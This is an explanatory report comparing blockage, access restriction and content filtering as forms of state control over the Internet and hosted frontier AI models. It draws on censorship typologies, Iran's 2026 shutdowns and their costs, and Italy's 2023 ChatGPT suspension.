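# Blocking, restricting and filtering: how governments grade access to the Internet and to frontier AI

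## What are the three ways to limit access to a technology?

Governments can limit access to a communication or computing technology in three ways. Blockage makes a technology or service unavailable to everyone in a population or territory. Access restriction keeps it available, but only to users who meet a condition, such as having a licence, a vetted identity, or a particular nationality or profession. Content filtering leaves the service open, but someone removes or refuses particular pages, requests or answers. For example, a government that objects to a video site can make the whole site unreachable, admit only registered journalists, or leave the site open and have its owner delete certain videos.

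Between 12 June and 1 July 2026, all three methods were used on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A US order barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. The company could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then restored one model for a set of approved US organisations and the other, with a stricter filter, for the general public, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

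Writers on Internet control do not use these words uniformly. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) call the difference between blocking and filtering "a matter of scale and perspective" and treat the terms as roughly equivalent in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, a paper for a committee that oversees the Internet's technical design. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open Internet, uses "blocking" for everything. The terms are hard to separate because cutting off one website is filtering if the unit is the whole web, but blocking if the unit is the website. Telling them apart therefore requires fixing the unit first, and the natural unit is the service the user set out to use.

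Barnes and colleagues also divide blocking systems by whether they target content, services or endpoints (the machines at either end of a connection). A machine only roughly stands in for a person, so restricting access by nationality or profession requires information about users that a network address does not supply.

Any of these controls can use either a blocklist, which permits everything not listed, or an allowlist, which refuses everything not listed. Most access restrictions use allowlists. The choice determines which mistakes are common, because omissions from an allowlist block legitimate use (overblocking), while omissions from a blocklist let prohibited use through (underblocking).

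### A request to a website

Suppose a user asks for a page on a foreign news site. The browser first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into numerical addresses, usually through the Internet provider's lookup server. It then connects to that address over the provider's network and through an international gateway, and the site's server sends the page back. Barnes and colleagues list eight ways to stop this exchange: three at the machines on either end, four in the network between them and one in the DNS.

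Software on the user's device can stop a request before it leaves. The Internet Society counts this among the most effective ways to block unwanted content, but *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes state-mandated device software as hard to scale and easy to circumvent. Both assessments can be right, because a library that filters its own computers controls the machines and wants the filter, while a citizen with government software on a private phone has a reason to remove it.

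Internet providers are a more common point of control. A government can easily list them and usually has legal power over them, and each provider can identify its own customers' traffic. A provider can block access by giving a false answer to the DNS lookup or by discarding all traffic to the server's address. It can also restrict access by customer, as a hotel network does when it withholds the full Internet until a guest pays.

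Encryption makes it harder for a provider to filter single pages. On an encrypted connection, the provider can see the server's numerical address and often its name, but not which page the user requested. A government that objects to one page may therefore have to either block the whole site or leave the page accessible. Hall and colleagues recount that China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for three days because of a single repository.

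A state can control the traffic of many providers from a single point at the border link, and can use that point to cut the country off from the rest of the Internet. Encryption limits filtering there just as it does at the provider. The state also can't use the border link to control material that passes between two users inside the country.

The server is the only place where all three methods can work precisely. Its operator decrypts each request, so it knows which page the user wants and, if the site has accounts, which user sent the request. The operator can close the site, turn away visitors without an approved account, or delete the page. A government can compel these steps only if it has some power over the operator, for instance because the servers are on its territory or the company needs a licence to do business there.

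### A request to a hosted AI model

A hosted model runs on an AI company's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, but they never receive the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Each request travels the same route as a request for a web page, through the user's device, the Internet provider and perhaps a border link. It then passes several more checkpoints, all controlled by the AI company.

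The first way to limit access is through the user's account. The company can ask a user for payment details, a country, an employer or an identity document, and refuse service based on the answer. Access restriction happens at this level, and the company can distinguish between users only by what it knows about them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the June order, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality.

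The next step is content filtering, which can happen at three points. A classifier, a smaller program separate from the model, screens the request and blocks it if it appears to fall in a prohibited category. Otherwise, the request goes to the model, which the company has trained to decline some tasks. A classifier can then screen the answer before the user receives it. Anthropic describes such a design for Fable 5, the public one of the two models that the June order covered. When a classifier blocks a request, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones.

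Blockage needs none of these checks. The company simply stops serving the model, and it disappears for every user in the world at once.

A company can limit different users of the same model in different ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the other model under the June order, are the same underlying system. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported at their launch that Fable 5, the public version, would refuse cybersecurity tasks, among others. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, organisations approved to use a model closed to the public. Restricting access partly replaces filtering here, because the company knows who the partners are and so screens their requests less strictly.

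A foreign government with no power over the AI company can act only on devices and networks, where a conversation with a chatbot is an encrypted connection to the company's servers. It can block the service, but it cannot remove one kind of answer from it unless the company cooperates.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives three examples from Chinese companies: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model independently of its developer, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), far more than a home computer can hold.

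Most of the checkpoints described above no longer apply when users run the weights on their own machines. Users don't need an account with the developer, and the developer's classifiers don't screen anything. The only remaining filter is the model's training, which may be weak. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

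Governments can still block download sites, limit the supply of chips, or regulate companies that host an open-weight model for paying customers. Those companies can require accounts and use classifiers. But governments have no practical way to recall copies that people already have.

### Two directions of control

Most research on Internet control is about states that block their own population from using a foreign service. In March 2014, for example, Turkey used false DNS answers to block Twitter and YouTube for almost a week. The state acts on networks inside its territory, but the foreign server still responds to anyone who reaches it. Users can therefore get around the block by finding another route, such as a DNS server abroad.

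A state can also keep foreigners from using its own technology. Woodward and Rogoyski call countries whose firms make frontier models producer states, in practice the United States and China, and countries that rely on models made elsewhere dependent states. By their account, the two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A producer state can block foreign users without touching foreign networks, by ordering the company to refuse their requests at its servers. Users may be able to disguise their country by taking another route through the network, but they would still need an approved account.

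The two directions also differ in reach. Barnes and colleagues observe that a block inside an access network affects only the people connected to that network, while a block by an application's provider can affect users across the Internet.

The main legal instrument for outward control is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign place or person. Because the rule covers people as well as places, the June 2026 order also required a licence to give a foreign national inside the United States access to the models. The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement through a general regulation or through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. A licence requirement is an access restriction with an allowlist, since the exporter must refuse every foreign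 recipient whom the government has not approved or exempted. It can still lead to blockage. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the June order did not itself require a general shutdown, although Anthropic disabled the models after receiving it.

Woodward and Rogoyski trace how American export controls reached AI in stages. In October 2022, the United States tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China. A January 2025 rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Legal commentators they cite describe the June 2026 order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The order also stretched existing doctrine, which had not generally treated foreign use of American software over a network as an export. People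 who already hold chips or model weights still have them after the rules change, but users of a hosted model lose it when the provider cuts off access.

### What "graded" can mean

A limit on access can be large or small in at least four respects, and a limit that is large in one may be small in another. The three ways to limit access therefore can't simply be ranked by severity, with filtering as the mildest and blocking as the harshest.

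The first two ways are to reduce how many people can use the technology and to reduce how much each of them can do with it. A measure can remove most of a service's usefulness without barring anyone. The Internet Society gives the example of throttling, in which a provider discards only some of the traffic, so that a site becomes slow or seems to go offline intermittently.

Duration is separate from both, and so is ease of reversal. In 2008 Pakistan's government asked for a block on YouTube inside the country. Pakistan Telecom carried it out by announcing false routes, which spread abroad. For many hours, networks around the world sent their YouTube traffic to Pakistan, as Hall and colleagues describe. The block was brief, but the company could not confine it to the country. Access to a hosted model is easier to restore. The US government lifted its controls on 30 June 2026, and global access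 to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By contrast, nobody can reverse a decision to give access by publishing a model's weights.

An example with invented numbers shows why the ranking by severity fails. Suppose a hosted model has one million legitimate users, each with one session a day. A filter wrongly interrupts 4 per cent of the sessions and hands them to a weaker model, which halves their value. The daily loss is 1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.5, or the equivalent of 20,000 full sessions. If 10,000 users are blocked instead and the rest have no filter, the loss is 10,000 sessions a day, half as much. The block causes the greater loss only when it covers more than 2 per cent of users, which is the share of sessions interrupted (4 per cent) multiplied by the share of value lost (half).

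The 4 per cent figure is plausible. The trade publication SecurityBrief Asia reported that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's filter stopped requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average at launch, although that includes requests it was right to stop. The calculation also treats every session as equally valuable, and the result would be different if the 10,000 blocked users were the people who keep hospital networks secure.

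## How do scholars classify government control of the Internet?

Researchers have classified government controls on the Internet since the early 2000s, but few use the three categories of blockage, access restriction and content filtering. Some rank countries by how much they control the Internet. Others group controls by type, for instance by the part of the network a government acts on, without treating one type as worse than another.

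### Ranking by severity

The OpenNet Initiative, a research project based mainly at Toronto, Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge, tested between 2002 and 2014 which websites people in different countries could reach. The Berkman Klein Center's *Access Denied* (2008), the first of the project's three main volumes, reported filtering in at least forty states. The project graded each country's filtering as selective, substantial or pervasive, with separate grades for political material, social material, material about conflict and security, and Internet tools. Selective filtering covers a few sites or one narrow subject, pervasive filtering covers a large share of the targeted material across several subjects, and substantial filtering lies in between. The grades measure only filtering, so they would not reflect other controls such as jailing bloggers.

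Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights, uses a broader measure. Its yearly *Freedom on the Net* report adds up points for obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. *Moving Beyond Regulatory Mechanisms* (Hunt, 2014), a political science thesis, shows that countries with similar totals can control the Internet in different ways. Myanmar scored 75 out of 100 and Saudi Arabia 70, with higher scores meaning less freedom. Only 1 per cent of people in Myanmar were online, and the country scored 20 of a possible 25 points for obstacles to access. In Saudi Arabia 54 per cent were online, and the government relied on a sophisticated filter and harsh defamation laws.

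Hunt also compared the Internet scores of 60 countries with Freedom House's scores for freedom in general and found a correlation of 0.85. Squaring that gives 0.72, so the two scores share nearly three quarters of their variation. The Internet score therefore mostly reflects how free a country is overall and gives little information about which method of control the government uses.

### Generations of control

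The OpenNet researchers found that their own tests missed many government controls. Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) found that only two former Soviet states filtered the web nationwide as a matter of policy, although governments across the region controlled information in other ways. The two researchers therefore divided controls into three generations.

First-generation controls block particular servers, addresses or keywords. In *Access Controlled*, Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues describe them as largely firewalls at key Internet gateways, with China's as the best-known example. Second-generation controls are laws and technical means that let a government deny access briefly, when it needs to, with less risk of discovery. Hunt's examples are Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, where such denials clustered around elections and demonstrations. With third-generation controls, a government competes with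 its opponents for the public's attention and may leave their sites open. The OpenNet Initiative's *Russia* (2010) warns that the absence of overt filtering there did not mean the Russian Internet was uncontested.

Deibert and Rohozinski admit they first treated the newer methods as anomalies, because the methods did not fit the Chinese pattern and the project's tests mostly failed to detect them. The generations are not a ranking, since a third-generation state may block nothing, and Hunt notes that China was a leader in each of the first two generations.

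The third volume, *Access Contested* (2011), gave its name to a period in the project's chronology. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) summarises that chronology as an open Internet until 2000, access denied from 2000 to 2005, then access controlled, and access contested from about 2010, when a debate began over how much control governments should have. These periods help describe the history of Internet control but can't classify a single measure, since a government today can use a method from any of them.

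### Effects on users

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, sorts controls by how they affect people. In her 2018 book *Censored*, she distinguishes fear, friction and flooding. Fear deters people from writing or reading something by threatening punishment. Friction increases the time, effort or money needed to reach information. Flooding puts out so much other material that people overlook what the government wants to hide.

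Friction helps explain why a government might impose a block that users can get around. In 2017 Ukraine ordered the blocking of major Russian platforms, including the social network Odnoklassniki. *Digital Control* (Lenz, Volpert and colleagues, 2026) cites a description of this policy as "friction-based", because people could still reach the platforms through a VPN, a service that reroutes traffic, but many had a reason to switch to Ukrainian or Western alternatives. The policy also counts as blockage, one of the three levers, since the levers describe what a government does to a service and friction describes what users then face.

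### Parts of the Internet

Eriksson and Giacomello (2009), in *Who controls the Internet?*, argue that control varies too much across time, place and subject for one general answer. They ask instead which aspects of the Internet an actor controls, and under what conditions. As Hunt sets out their scheme, it has three dimensions:

- Access is people's ability to connect. A government can control it through computers and Internet providers, or through cables and other physical equipment.
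- Functionality is the technical quality of use, including connection speed, software and the protocols that computers use to exchange data.
- Activity is what people do once they are online. Filtering, surveillance and propaganda all act on it.

Hunt adds punishment of authors and legal pressure on the companies that carry their material, and classes both as activity. Clark, Faris and colleagues (2017) report in *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* that growing pressure on the major platforms reduced what users had gained from encryption.

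Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, identifies six strategies governments use to deal with points of control, the places in the network where somebody can shape or restrict the flow of information. Governments can build a route around a point of control, neutralise it with a new technical layer, break it up by law, share its governance, secretly take it over, or create smaller local versions. Brazil chose the first strategy after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that American intelligence was collecting traffic at cable landing points in the United States. With European support, it sped up work on a direct cable to Europe.

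Most of these strategies affect who will be able to use a particular means of control later. Brazil's cable, for example, did not block anything, but it weakened the United States' ability to intercept Brazilian traffic. Ortiz Freuler does not rank the strategies, and he says the list is not exhaustive.

### Types of country

Hunt's own typology sorts whole countries into six models by comparing governments on six dimensions, including their ideas about regulation, the share of the population online and the institutions that carry out control. In the Cuban model, which includes North Korea and Myanmar, a state agency controls the connection and admits only a small elite. The Chinese model combines wide access with heavy filtering. In the Russian model the state filters little and competes for attention. The other three are an American model, a European model and a developmental model for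 poorer countries with liberalising economies.

Hunt calls the models ideal types and does not try to fit every country into one. The models are also dated. He placed Iran with China, among states that promote the Internet while policing its content, but by 2026 Lenz and colleagues listed shutdowns among Iran's primary controls, after a near-total cut in its outside connections that February.

For their own comparison, Lenz and colleagues drew 20 countries at random: five from each of Freedom House's three categories (free, partly free and not free) and five that *Freedom on the Net* does not cover. They coded each country on four dimensions, using published studies and reports:

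- legal and regulatory controls
- technical filtering
- information flooding, such as propaganda from paid commenters
- infrastructure denial, meaning total or near-total shutdowns and disconnections.

Each control counts as primary, secondary or occasional, or not observed, and the results form a "sliding scale". Democracies such as Germany rely mainly on law, a middle group that includes Vietnam combines filtering with flooding, and the most restrictive states, such as North Korea, prevent people from connecting at all.

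The country codes only partly support this. Legal control is primary in 17 of the 20 countries, including all five that Freedom House rates "not free", so it hardly sets democracies apart. Technical filtering is primary in 14, among them Canada, Italy and Spain. The other two dimensions show sharper differences. None of the five "free" countries has flooding as a primary control or any observed infrastructure denial. Infrastructure denial is primary in only Iran, Eritrea, North Korea and Turkmenistan, which all have very low scores for political freedom. But China and Syria score about as low and use it only occasionally.

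Less free states therefore seem mostly to add controls to those that democracies also use. Disconnection largely replaces other controls only in Eritrea and North Korea, where almost nobody is online, so the government has little to filter. The sample covers about a tenth of the world's states, and the coding does not distinguish between absent controls and missing evidence.

### A service slowed until it is barely usable

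In March 2021 the Russian government slowed Twitter nationwide to pressure the company into removing activists' posts. Such throttling is a good test for a typology because the service remains reachable.

Zhang and Sastry classify controls by how noticeable and lasting they are. At a hard chokepoint, such as a platform that deletes a post, the loss is permanent and easy to detect. At a soft chokepoint, the interference is temporary and looks like ordinary network trouble or ordinary content. They class throttling as soft. This makes sense when users blame a bad connection, but it fits the Twitter case poorly, because throttling could put pressure on the company only if the company knew about it.

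Lenz and colleagues classify throttling as infrastructure denial. Their example is Indonesia, which slowed uploads on WhatsApp and Facebook during riots after the 2019 election to stop images and videos from spreading. Text still worked, so this was much milder than the near-total shutdowns by which they define the category. Throttling fits more naturally under functionality in Eriksson and Giacomello's scheme, which is where Hunt places Bahrain, whose government slowed the Internet to hinder protesters from uploading videos. Yet Hunt also doubts that governments control connection quality in order to control content, although Bahrain did so.

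Throttling counts as friction in Roberts's classification. It also belongs to the second generation of controls, because it is temporary and hard to detect. The OpenNet grades have no obvious place for it, because a slow page still loads. Hunt's models classify national systems and Ortiz Freuler's strategies classify changes to the network's structure, so neither covers throttling.

Under the three levers, slowing a whole service for everyone is partial blockage, because no user can qualify for an exemption and the slowdown affects all material. It becomes full blockage once people can no longer do what they use the service for. If a provider slows the service for only some customers, such as those without a registered identity, the measure is an access restriction.

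The Indonesian case is closer to filtering, with file size as a proxy for content. Suppose a government cuts a connection from 10 megabits a second to 0.1. A 5-megabyte photograph (40 megabits) that took 4 seconds to send now takes 400, almost seven minutes. A one-kilobyte text message still takes less than a tenth of a second. The speed limit therefore stops most pictures but barely affects text conversations.

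The typologies classify throttling differently because they use different criteria, such as where the government acts or how easily people notice. Classifying a slowdown requires knowing which users it affects and what they can still do, as well as the technique used.

### Mapping the typologies onto the three levers

The table shows where the three levers and a throttled service would fit in each typology. The typologies do not use these terms, so the matches are approximate.

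| Typology | Blockage | Access restriction | Content filtering | Outside the three levers | Throttled service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNet grades | Whole sites, graded as filtering | No category | Selective to pervasive | None | No grade |
| Generations (Deibert and Rohozinski) | First and second | No category | First | Third | Second |
| Roberts | Friction | Friction | Friction | Fear and flooding | Friction |
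| Eriksson and Giacomello | Access | Access | Activity | Surveillance and propaganda, under activity | Functionality |
| Hunt's country models | Cuban | Cuban | Chinese | Much of the Russian and American models | No category |
| Zhang and Sastry | Hard | Hard, through identity checks | Hard or soft | Diversion of attention, under soft | Soft |
| Ortiz Freuler | No category | No category | No category | All six strategies | No category |
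| Lenz and colleagues | Infrastructure denial, or technical filtering for single services | Split among categories | Technical filtering | Flooding | Infrastructure denial |

Only the OpenNet grades measure severity directly. The sliding scale of Lenz and colleagues ranks countries by political freedom and then matches methods to the ranks, which does not show that one method does more harm than another. Zhang and Sastry rate the collateral damage of "hard" chokepoints as greater but worry more about "soft" ones, because people may not know that anyone is controlling what they see, so the terms do not rank severity. The remaining schemes define categories without ranking them.

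Access restriction fits the table least well. North Korea lets a few approved institutions and members of the elite use the global Internet, which is an allowlist, but Lenz and colleagues classify the country under infrastructure denial because almost everyone else is cut off. They also describe Iran's special connections for politically vetted users but do not assign such arrangements a category. Researchers of Internet control have mostly studied what a whole population can reach. For frontier AI, where the June 2026 order was based on nationality, which users get access is at least as important.

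### What the levers leave out

A government can leave every service open to everyone and still change what people read and write by watching them, frightening them, or burying what they say under other material. In Thailand, police arrested two journalists in 2024 over their coverage of anti-monarchy graffiti. Vietnam has a military unit of more than 10,000 people, Force 47, that fills social media with messages supporting the state. Lenz and colleagues report both cases, and neither made a service unavailable. Counting only the three levers would therefore understate how much these governments control.

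Filters can also be used for surveillance. Zhang and Sastry describe YY, a Chinese social network whose app checks chats against lists of forbidden keywords on the user's own device. When the app finds one, it sends the text and the identities of the sender and recipient to the company's server. Users who suspect that the filter reports them may also avoid subjects that are not on the lists.

Law differs from surveillance and flooding because governments often use it to make somebody use a lever. Canadian courts, for example, ordered Internet providers to block a pirate television service. German law required large social networks to delete illegal posts within fixed periods. Lenz and colleagues treat this as regulation rather than technical filtering, but under the definitions used here it is content filtering by a company. Part of the contrast they draw between democracies and other states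 may therefore be a difference in who operates the filter.

### Categories that apply to a hosted AI model

Eriksson and Giacomello's three dimensions also fit a hosted model well. Access corresponds to the account, and activity to what a user asks and receives. Functionality covers how fast or capable the model is, and the test for throttling applies here too. A daily cap on requests for all users is partial blockage. A lower cap for users without a vetted identity is an access restriction. When Fable 5's classifiers stop a request and pass it to an older model, this is filtering because the drop in quality depends on the content.

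Fear and friction also apply to AI. An identity check takes users time. An account links each request to a person, so the company, or a government that can compel it, may be able to see who asked what. Flooding works differently because nobody else can post in a private conversation with a chatbot. The nearest equivalent is changing the model's answers.

Zhang and Sastry include AI models among both hard and soft chokepoints. They cite research showing that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen are highly likely to reject questions about Chinese political figures, while two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refuse many questions about people born in Russia. Users can see a refusal but may not notice a slanted answer, which can occur without an instruction to the model. Roberts and Eddie Yang compared word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near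 them in a body of text. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, associated democracy and freedom with less favorable words. Censorship of training text can therefore affect users of a model that has no filter.

The categories based on national networks apply least well to frontier AI. Infrastructure denial, for example, does not describe a company switching off its own model on its government's orders. Hunt's country models have the same limitation, because they mainly describe how states govern Internet use at home. Ortiz Freuler's strategies fit better, since they include what a government can do when somebody abroad holds the point of control.

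## What happens when a government cuts off a whole service?

A government that wants to cut off a service, or the whole Internet, usually starts by ordering the companies that carry the traffic to do it. They can rarely refuse because they need licences to operate. China's industry ministry, for example, grants a new Internet provider its permit only after verifying that it follows the state's censorship rules (Poetranto, 2026, *The Architecture of Digital Repression*). After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the Qatari operator Ooredoo said it had "regretfully complied" with directives to limit mobile access. Ooredoo and Norway's Telenor left the country in 2022, and buyers with links to the military took over their networks.

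A government needs fewer orders if it controls the transit providers, which carry traffic between other networks. China, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates allow only state-owned companies to provide transit. Poetranto adds that pressuring transit providers is less likely to cause a public backlash, because most people don't know how these providers operate.

### How a country goes offline

Networks on the Internet announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a country's gateway withdraws these announcements, networks abroad no longer have a route into the country. Egypt became unreachable this way in January 2011. The disadvantage for a government is that ministries and banks lose their connections too.

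Iran avoided this problem on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reconstructs the day from the monitoring company Kentik's traffic records. Late that morning, Greenwich time, the state telecom company began withdrawing the routes for IPv6, the newer of the Internet's two address systems, which carries less than 1 per cent of the traffic into Iran. Traffic on the older system, IPv4, began to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. About 98 per cent of the IPv4 routes stayed in place, so equipment at the edge of the network must have been blocking the traffic. Keeping the routes meant the authorities could readmit chosen users while everyone else stayed offline.

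Outsiders can easily miss a shutdown of this kind. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that in June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran left its routes alone but filtered traffic at the national gateway, which reduced international traffic by about 90 per cent. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* reports that many Iranian networks remained visible in global routing data that month, although nobody abroad could reach the services inside them. Local cuts are even harder to detect. In the ten days before the January 2026 shutdown, users in parts of Tehran and several other cities lost service, but Madory's national traffic figures did not show it.

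### Why a block hits unrelated services

Providers can block a single service by name or by address. Since January 2021, Russia has required all its Internet providers to use a national DNS run by the Internet regulator. The regulator can therefore stop a site's name from working, or redirect users to another site, without relying on each provider to maintain its own blocklist.

Blocks on addresses often hit the wrong services because cloud companies and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users, put many customers behind the same address. *DNS at Risk* (2025), a report by the Internet infrastructure trade group i2Coalition, says that Spanish blocks against illegal sports streams disrupted other customers of the same cloud providers, and that Italian anti-piracy blocks have affected Google Drive.

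Blocking a domain name spares unrelated sites that share its IP address, but it blocks everything under that name. In 2011, American authorities seized the domain mooo.com, under which many people ran their own sites, and mistakenly took down more than 84,000 lawful ones. The i2Coalition's members have a commercial interest in opposing blocking orders, but the Internet Society also found that shared addresses cause much unintended blocking. It considers address blocking better suited to stopping a particular application than particular content.

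### How often governments do this

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counts shutdowns each year with a coalition of more than 366 groups. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 accompanied protests, and the authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of those.

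The count includes blocks on single platforms, missile strikes that knocked out Ukrainian networks, and permit fees that cut off satellite Internet in two refugee camps in Chad for three days. Each event has the same weight, whether it lasts an hour in one town or months across a country, so the totals can't show whether people spent more time offline in 2025 than in 2024. Rosson and Anthonio warn that some shutdowns go unreported, and they revise the figures for earlier years as new evidence appears.

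### Iran's second shutdown of 2026

Service in Iran began to recover in late January, but the government shut the Internet down again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level, according to Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites. The shutdown lasted until 26 May. Newswav's *Iran partially lifts longest internet shutdown in history, data shows* reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured it at 2,093 hours, or just over 87 days. News reports that give 88 days presumably count both the first day and the last.

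NetBlocks called Iran's shutdown the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, but Madory (2026) points out in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that Libya was offline for nearly six months in 2011. He considers Iran's shutdown arguably the largest that any government has ordered, because Iran has about 90 million people, 15 times as many as Libya had then.

Estimates of the recovery depended on whether they measured connectivity (whether devices can connect) or traffic (how much data they move). NetBlocks put connectivity at 86 per cent of its earlier level on 27 May, but Kentik put traffic at about 40 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Filterwatch (2026) reported that by 28 May traffic had reached about 60 per cent of its level before the January shutdown. YouTube and Instagram remained heavily restricted, as they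 had been before the protests.

The government said the shutdown protected the country from enemy intelligence and cyberattacks. Madory cites the analyst Sara Bazoobandi, who argues that it did not meaningfully limit the attackers' military capabilities but cut citizens off from the outside world and concealed atrocities. The government's exceptions also weaken its case, because military officials and diplomats kept full access even though hackers were more likely to target them than ordinary users.

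### What the shutdown cost

The clearest published calculation comes from ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). It multiplies the digital economy's share of national output, about 4 per cent, by Iran's average daily output of $1,016 million:

0.04 × $1,016 million = $40.6 million a day

By mid-April Iran had spent 66 days of the year offline, at an estimated cost of about $2.7 billion. At the same daily rate, the roughly 107 days offline up to 26 May would have cost about $4.3 billion.

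The formula overstates losses by counting the digital economy's output as zero during the shutdown, although some businesses had special access and domestic services partly worked. But it also leaves out losses outside the digital economy, such as those of a shop that finds its customers through Instagram. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses at about the same amount.

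ASL19 cites an official estimate of 5 trillion tomans a day, about $38 million, as support for its own. The two estimates agree less than they seem to, because the official one includes side effects that ASL19's formula leaves out. For the core of the digital economy alone, the communications minister gave a figure a tenth as large, less than $4 million a day.

NetBlocks estimated a loss of more than $2.6 billion after more than 70 days, according to ThePrint, which is about $37 million a day. It uses its *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, an online calculator that applies published methods to public economic data to produce what it calls "rough estimates". In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, an Iranian industry official gave a lower estimate of $10 million to $15 million a day for all losses, including indirect ones. The second shutdown cost between $0.9 billion, based on his lowest figure, and $7 billion,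 based on Kolahi's highest of about $80 million a day.

These totals don't show how the cost fell on individuals. During the shutdown, Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte, a hundred times the normal rate of about $2.25 for 30 gigabytes. A gamer in Isfahan told the Los Angeles Times that he had lost much of the audience he had spent years building. A formula based on daily output leaves out any such losses that continue after the connection returns.

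### How users respond to a sudden block

A block on one service leaves people with the rest of the Internet, and many use it to protest or to find a way around the block. On 4 September 2025 Nepal banned 26 social media platforms that had not complied with new registration rules. The ban gave people an immediate reason to protest, and the protests soon turned to corruption and the economy. Security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon after.

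China's block on Instagram had a less visible effect. The app had worked normally on the mainland for years until the government blocked it in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked Instagram users whose posts were tagged with a location in mainland China to see who was still active after the block. They also examined app download rankings, new Twitter accounts in China, and views of Wikipedia pages that China had already blocked.

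About half of the users stopped using Instagram, so the block did much of what the government presumably wanted. But Hobbs and Roberts estimate that it also led millions of people to get VPNs. One VPN app rose from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to the top ten. New Twitter accounts increased several-fold, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Users who had shown little interest in politics began to read blocked political pages and follow Chinese activists.

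Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and it depends on how people weigh the effort of getting around censorship. Suppose setting up a VPN takes a user 5 units of effort, and she values banned political news at 2 units and Instagram at 6. Before the block, a VPN would give her only the news, so she doesn't bother. After the block, it would give her both, worth 8 in total, so she sets one up. She can then read the news with almost no extra effort.

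This is why it matters how suddenly a service is blocked. People who have never used a service place little value on it, and users of a service that gets worse slowly have time to move to a domestic alternative. An abrupt block takes away something people already use every day. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the Hong Kong protests also gave people a reason to look for uncensored news. The effect requires that users still have some connection to the outside world, which most Iranians did not have in March 2026.

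### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to cut off a major chatbot, and it did so without blocking network traffic. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not properly inform the people whose data it collected, and had no age check to protect children. A chatbot can't answer without processing what users type, so OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

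The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days to cancel out events that affected all of Europe. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost working time looking for another way in.

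Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and measures the quality as well as the quantity of their work. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive, mainly on routine tasks. Because this second study has a much larger sample, the 50 per cent figure shouldn't be quoted as the general effect of losing a chatbot.

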